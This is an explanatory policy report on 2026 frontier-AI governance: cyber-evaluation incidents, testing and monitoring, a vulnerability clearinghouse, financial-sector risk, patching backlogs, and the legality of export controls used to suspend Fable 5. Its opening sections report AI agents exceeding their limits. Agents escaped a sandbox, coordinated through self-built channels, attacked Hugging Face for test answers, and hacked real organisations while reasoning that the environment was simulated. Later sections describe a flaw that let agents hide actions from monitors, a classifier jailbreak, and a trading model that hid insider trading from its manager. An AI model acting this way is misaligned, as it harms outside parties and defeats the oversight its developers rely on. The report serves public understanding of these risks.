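OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke out of a supposedly sealed environment. In July they attacked Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cyber test. The trouble had started in May, according to a summary of a talk by OpenAI researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, when a model that lacked a file it needed began asking other models for it. Soon agents in separate tests were leaving each other messages and helping each other. On 4 July their changes to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI withdrew the privileges the agents had gained, removed their messaging platform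 and carried on training. Within days the agents had built another platform, and they later reached the internet. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding the scope of the test.

That attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that built them.

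The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while its written reasoning still described the internet around it as simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its victim was real. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. It was also cautiously encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped.

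In September, Anthropic reported a closer investigation that undermined both conclusions. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes after changing the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The research model that stopped in July continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

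The reruns are strong evidence against judging a model by one transcript or by its own account of what it believed, but they don't establish a hidden motive. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, and its analyses of their internal activity gave only weak evidence that their statements differed from their internal states. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed some records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

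None of Anthropic's pre-release checks had revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The improvement may be real, but because the models recognised the test, their results are weak evidence of how they would behave outside one.

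### Testing as a hazard in itself

The summer's incidents showed that a model can be dangerous even in a cyber range, which had usually been considered safe because everything in it is fictional. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its filters, give it a difficult goal and let it work for hours. They may also connect it to the internet for realism. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they produce a more dangerous system than the one the public will get, often before anyone knows how capable it is.

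Other testers had similar problems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI models internet access and found that they had broken into a real website, which again shared its name with a fictional company. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures for tests with internet access. Meta also found that its models had hacked outside companies. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties. But outsiders had attacked METR. In March they stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they probed its systems. A tester that holds unreleased models without safeguards would be a much more attractive target.

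Outsiders caught some of the damage, and some went unnoticed for months. In AISI's case, a volunteer's refusal stopped the malicious code. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which was in April. AISI's ordinary security monitoring raised the alarm, and staff ended all the runs within an hour, but the agents had been active since 25 July. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

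AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding controls on which outside systems an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that a task has a permitted solution. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and has since set security requirements for partners who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out further changes. OpenAI paused one form of training on the models it intended to release next for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

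Better monitoring would probably have prevented much of this behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught it. The filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. Monitors that check actions seem safer than those that rely on explanations, at least for a model that reasons like Mythos 5.

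Companies have also let outsiders check their work. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks, and AISI planned to have METR review AISI's own incident. Earlier, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had a researcher inside OpenAI. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The two nonprofits had not verified the fixes and had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from their public summary.

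## How do reviews deal with risks to the economy?

Official tests measure a model's ability to attack computer networks or its knowledge of biology, but not its effect on the economy. Officials still cite at least three economic worries as reasons for reviewing models. Attackers could use a model to disrupt banks, hospitals and utilities. American developers could lose their lead to cheaper Chinese rivals. And a model could put people out of work or change prices even if nobody misuses it. The American process deals mainly with disruption, while officials track the competition by testing Chinese models that are already public. No government appears to estimate a model's effect on jobs or prices before its release.

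### Why the Treasury helps lead

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* attributes part of the alarm to threats to the systems that move money between banks. These systems are an obvious target because so many firms depend on them.

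Bessent then pressed for a government response. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that in May he privately complained about the slow pace of AI policy and thought a top White House cyber official was not moving quickly enough. The June order required the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and to help design the review framework. Frazier, writing in the online journal Lawfare, finds it unclear why the Treasury should run a cybersecurity clearinghouse and suggests that Bessent's "outsized" influence on AI policy may explain it.

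There is also a practical argument for involving the Treasury. Bessent told senators that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries can learn from them, FedScoop reported. But the sector with the best defences then also has the most powerful sponsor. The order's section on frontier models names neither the health department nor the Energy Department, though it does direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

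### How GOLD EAGLE is meant to work

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. It exists because many organisations are now using powerful models to search the same software for flaws. This wastes effort, and the software's maintainers receive several reports of the same flaw.

The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate each other's work. It checks that each reported flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. A report that passes opens a case in VINCE, which CISA already used to disclose flaws privately to software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). The government then helps decide which flaws are most urgent and helps get the patches to the organisations that need them.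 Software makers still have to write most of the patches, and CISA describes the clearinghouse as a supplement to their work.

*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, gives the economic case for such a body. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software pays the full cost of the search, but every other user shares the benefit. Each firm therefore has a reason to search less than is best for the whole system. Coordinated scanning and shared information can partly correct this.

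Firms also have reasons not to share information. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the order does not address whether the public could obtain a company's submissions under the Freedom of Information Act, or whether regulators could use them against the company. Another law supplied the main protections for sharing such information, but when GOLD EAGLE began, Congress had authorised them only until 30 September 2026. Participation is voluntary, so a hospital group that fears a lawsuit can stay out.

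Experts interviewed in August for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises about the clearinghouse were overblown, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. In its launch announcement, the government promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures for how many flaws had been fixed.

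### What financial authorities concluded

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated the cost of attempting a full attack like the one in AISI's 32-step simulation. An attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though a cheap model may never succeed. At Mythos Preview's success rate of three in ten, each success would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000 if every attempt used all its tokens. That is still cheap for a criminal group hoping for a large ransom, although the simulated network had no defenders.

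The bulletin argues that costs may favour attackers even if both sides adopt the new models equally fast, because a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. It also found that newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The later figure covers only seven weeks and partly reflects a growing software industry with more people looking for flaws.

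British authorities became more worried over the spring. On 22 April, an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). By mid-May, the Bank, the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority were warning in a joint statement that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster, at greater scale and for less money. The statement, reported in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026), advised firms to consider automated defences that could keep up with AI-driven attacks, as FCA (2026) guidance sets out.

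Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, gave Parliament a more cautious account in July. Like AISI, he warned against reading too much into simulated attacks, and he noted that the strongest models were expensive to run and available only to trusted partners. But he did not expect those limits to last. He said the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how quickly firms fix their security flaws, how the technology develops and how soon malicious users get access to it.

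The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios, and in all of them firms may have to deal with many more software flaws. Bailey warned that this could be a systemic risk even if nobody attacks. Every patch changes a working system, and firms that rush to install many patches with less testing are more likely to cause an outage. If firms share a supplier, one bad patch could affect all of them. The Bank is therefore considering whether some firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or switch to a stand-in service that provides the minimum customers need.

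Euro area officials share these worries and also worry about losing access to models. In a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited a warning that the time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. She also noted that the American export controls in June had abruptly cut Europe off from two advanced models. Controls meant to keep a model from attackers can therefore also take it away from banks that use it to find flaws in their own systems.

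Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките* relays an October Reuters report that European banks feared American banks would get new models first. According to the report, the ECB had given banks until the end of that month to submit plans for dealing with AI-assisted attacks. Three American regulators were asking banks whether they could monitor and stop their own AI agents, but were still gathering information and had not imposed any requirements.

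These authorities supervise banks and do not decide whether a developer may release a model. They use the published results of model tests as a warning of what banks will face. Bailey and the Bank for International Settlements staff both relied on AISI's evaluations. The bulletin also suggests involving the operators of critical financial systems in testing new models before release, because the operators know which failures would do the most damage.

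### The patching bottleneck

Early access for defenders is useful only if they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. The best public evidence on how quickly flaws get fixed comes from Anthropic's ledger of those its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed as of 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 4,866 others reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws reported to them.

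The dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows a higher count of patched flaws, 629 of the 5,087 reported, or about 12 per cent. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 629 include the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. The dashboard counts any patch that follows a report, even if the maintainer never replied. Its figure is probably more accurate, but even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws were still unpatched.

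The choice of measure affects the trend even more. VulnCheck found just 15 more fixes in the November ledger than in the one it had examined in early September. The dashboard figures show 208 more, with the September total taken from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| Count | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
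| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

So maintainers kept fixing flaws, although VulnCheck's comparison suggests they almost stopped. The percentage fixed is also lower because they had little time to deal with the newest reports. Both counts leave out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so Project Glasswing as a whole has probably fixed many more. But neither count shows how many users have installed the patches.

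Checking the reports takes a lot of human work. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed that 94 per cent of those they reviewed were real. That rate includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. More than 60 per cent of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity.

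Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A maintainer who cannot trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested, because attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. The low number could also mean that maintainers fixed most of these flaws before attackers learned of them. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

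Maintainers have recently patched about a hundred of these flaws a month, according to the dashboard, and more than 4,000 are waiting. Holding a model back for the 30 days that the June order allows would therefore barely reduce the backlog, but it could matter greatly if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first. GOLD EAGLE's work on priorities is thus more valuable than another source of reports, though money and staff for maintainers might help more than either.

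### Chinese and American models on cost

CAISI compares the cost of models as well as their abilities. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that it placed about eight months behind the American frontier, it looked for an American model of similar quality and price. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It then calculated the average cost of running each model on the tasks that both had solved.

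DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI left out its private programming test because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and an abstract reasoning test because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

Part of the variation comes from how the companies charge. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task with 5,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 of output would cost about 18 cents with DeepSeek and 23 cents with OpenAI. A task with 200,000 tokens of new input and 20,000 of output would cost about 42 cents with DeepSeek and 24 cents with OpenAI. In practice, one model may need many more tokens than the other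 to solve the same problem, so CAISI measured the cost of whole tasks.

The result does not show that Chinese AI is generally cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small American model, and customers who needed the abilities of GPT-5.5 could not get them from DeepSeek. The calculation also uses DeepSeek's own prices, but other companies can download the model and charge more or less for it, and customers can run it on their own machines.

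These comparisons inform industrial policy more than decisions about release. DeepSeek had already published its model, and the June order does not make an American model's price or market position a ground for delaying it. But concern about competition influences the officials who run the reviews. Bessent has described the aim as a balance between innovation and safety that keeps America ahead of China. In September he told Congress that the country needed more open-source models, and that Chinese firms were distilling closed American ones, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The framework's reported exclusion of open-weight models fits that aim, whether or not it was the reason.

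Cheaper models could also unsettle financial markets even if they benefit users, a risk that no capability test measures. The ECB warned in November that AI companies' share prices depend on "ambitious earnings expectations", which cheaper competitors could undermine. Companies increasingly borrow to build AI infrastructure, so losses could spread from shares to bonds, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

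### Jobs and prices

The June order does not call for any estimate of effects on employment or prices. CAISI's public evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some of those skills are relevant to people's jobs, but CAISI did not try to predict how employers would use them.

It would be difficult to predict a model's effect on jobs from its test score, because a model with a given score could lead companies to hire either fewer people or more. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 78 per cent on CAISI's private programming test, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language. A company that pays programmers for this work might hire fewer of them, or it might rewrite old software that it could never afford to rewrite before, and hire more people to plan and check the work.

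Even investors struggle with such questions. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the Mythos announcement, although a more dangerous internet might increase demand for their products. Aldasoro and colleagues report that many people took the drop as a sign that existing security products might become obsolete. They also note a more benign explanation, that companies might use the new models to defend themselves.

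Economic effects are also hard to attribute to one model. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills within weeks, so a review that delayed one product would have barely changed what employers could soon buy elsewhere.

Some effects on prices would be easier to test. Lagarde cited an experiment in which AI trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. In another experiment, a model playing a trader acted on inside information and hid its reasoning from its manager. Evaluators could run experiments like these before a release, but they could not learn from them whether many firms would rely on similar models and all sell at once, because that depends on who adopts the models. In one survey this year, only 5 per cent of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

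Governments and central banks instead track jobs and prices after release, using surveys and employment statistics. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) covers weaker labour demand and the adoption of AI in finance and the wider economy. Economists can also compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in other occupations. They pay particular attention to young workers, because a firm can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone. The evidence from 2026 on this group is mixed. High interest rates and weak demand can also reduce hiring, and new models appear too often for anyone to isolate the effect of one release.

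## Can the US government stop a release?

The US government can cut off access to a closed American model, at least for a few weeks. It did so in June 2026 with a letter to Anthropic. The same month, it asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and OpenAI did. Nobody knows whether the letter was lawful, because officials restored access before any court ruled. Neither approach works on a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

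### From a request to an order

In April the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, which the company was then giving only to selected defenders. A request like this has no legal force, and at that time no public rule specified what would happen if a developer refused.

Anthropic launched two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent a combined thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

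At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

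Commerce's letter restricted foreigners' use of both models but left Americans free to use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide that evening. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could, in theory, have kept serving Americans.

### The danger that officials alleged

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the fullest public account of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, according to Sacks, the company refused.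 A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, mentions only the vulnerabilities and describes them as minor and previously known. Anthropic acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June, after trying the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same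 exploit.

If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the decision. They wrote that Mythos-class models are quite good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising flaws.

Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, was once Facebook's chief security officer and now works for an AI security start-up. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Stamos conceded that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs. Stamos thinks it stands out because it can work for hours through something as large as the Linux kernel, collect flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Amazon had not claimed to get that from Fable. It had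 got individual flaws and a single demonstration, which GPT-5.5 would provide without a jailbreak, so Amazon had defeated a protection that competing products did not have.

The protection is a classifier that Anthropic set to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these refusals a safety margin, and says that the jailbreaks reported so far have only got through requests within that margin. A developer with a wide margin will tend to have more jailbreaks to report than a developer with none, even if its model is harder to misuse. Treating any jailbreak as grounds for a recall would therefore penalise developers for being cautious.

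Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. No such scale existed on 12 June, so officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

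The government's best defence is that it had to decide quickly. A trick that gets past a classifier for one task may also work for more dangerous ones, and Anthropic itself said the model behind the classifier was better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials may also have had classified evidence. But none of this explains why the letter covered Mythos 5. The alleged jailbreak was of Fable, and the only outside users of Mythos 5 were partners Anthropic had chosen.

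Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI has tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, its assessment can hardly have been the reason for the letter. But CAISI may have reached that view later, and Anthropic is the only public source for it.

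### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials knew who would use it.

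Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help with testing. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. A regulator that attached similar conditions to a licence would normally publish them.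 Anthropic and the government negotiated in private, so the next developer has no clear guidance on what it would have to do.

The government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request, without needing a letter. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released the model only to a small group. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* puts the group at about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House. The list was not public, and other organisations had no way to apply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. It still waited until the administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later.

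### The rules that Lutnick cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets these controls by publishing rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. In April 2025 BIS used one to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to the National Law Review.

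Such letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter that covers every foreign national is unprecedented.

Lutnick cited one regulation and one section of the Act. The regulation restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, particularly since the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the models. The ban applied to a Canadian nurse as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. Commerce could answer that an online service cannot reliably tell them apart, so only a general ban would keep the officer out. But that justifies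 a ban only if Fable's safeguards would have failed to stop the officer from doing harm, which Anthropic disputed.

The section of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act also requires the department to consult other agencies and notify the public when it identifies such technologies. In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had first given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

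Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His explanation covers how BIS handles these letters in general, but it doesn't show that Commerce could skip the separate process for emerging technologies.

### Is a prompt an export?

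Even if the controls were valid, they could restrict only exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

Export controls apply most clearly to a model's weights. The weights are the technology itself, so sending them abroad is an export. Letting a foreign national see them inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A control on Fable's weights would not have affected its customers, because the weights never leave the servers, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of those researchers to fix the problem that worried officials.

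A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is not a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

Commerce might reply that customers can extract a model's abilities from its answers by distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with difficulty, recover the human-readable source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Given that rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make access to a model's answers a deemed export.

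In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover remote use. One chamber's opinion does not decide what an older statute means, but it does not help the government argue that existing law already covers such use.

The model's answers are a more promising basis for control. Export regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer containing attack code might qualify. The customer also receives the answer. However, Lutnick restricted two whole models without mentioning any category of answer, and most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with controlled items.

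The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case more broadly, arguing that controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* accepts that the government can control software, but notes that the rules were designed for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Fable, however, was a service that people could use continuously from anywhere.

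Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later judgement is more reliable because the letter cites a regulation that fits the ban poorly.

### Other powers, and the courts

The government could also try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. The Act seems to give the government more room than export law does. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is an even weaker basis for the Fable ban, because it protects "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The existing emergency order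 on information technology was also written for imports from foreign adversaries. A new declaration could fix that, but it would not remove the protection for informational materials.

The government may also be able to use an existing rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The National Law Review found that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule but never removed the text, although several legal commentators treat it as rescinded. In its regulatory plan, Commerce says that a new rule "will formally rescind" the old one. Until then, officials could presumably resume enforcement without writing a new rule. They would still have to explain how a control on exporting weights applies to people who send questions to a model without receiving its weights.

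The disclaimer of licensing in Trump's June executive order does not prevent any of this, but the ban fit poorly with the order. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order gives Commerce only a consultative role in developing the classified tests, and that Lutnick acted before those tests could have begun.

A company fighting an export control in court has fewer arguments than usual because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the general law on challenging federal agencies. The company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

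Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers.

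Courts can move fairly fast in such disputes, but a short ban may end before a judge can decide whether it was legal. On 27 February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and designated the company a supply chain risk. A judge blocked parts of those measures on 26 March, 27 days later. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If officials withdraw a ban within three weeks, they may get what they want from a developer before any ruling.

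### Free speech and model weights

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who served in the Trump administration, thinks the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ball, who wants lawyers to look for cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are forms of protected expression.

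Model weights may not count as speech under the First Amendment, because they are a long list of numbers that nobody reads for a message and that a computer uses much as it uses any other program. The argument for treating them as speech is that researchers publish and study them, and that the model they make up produces language. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections anyway.

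American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights would be such a rule if weights count as speech. The outcome would then depend largely on the government's reason for blocking a release. Courts are more tolerant of restrictions unrelated to the views expressed, so the government could more easily defend blocking a model because it could hack into power stations than because officials disliked its answers about politics.

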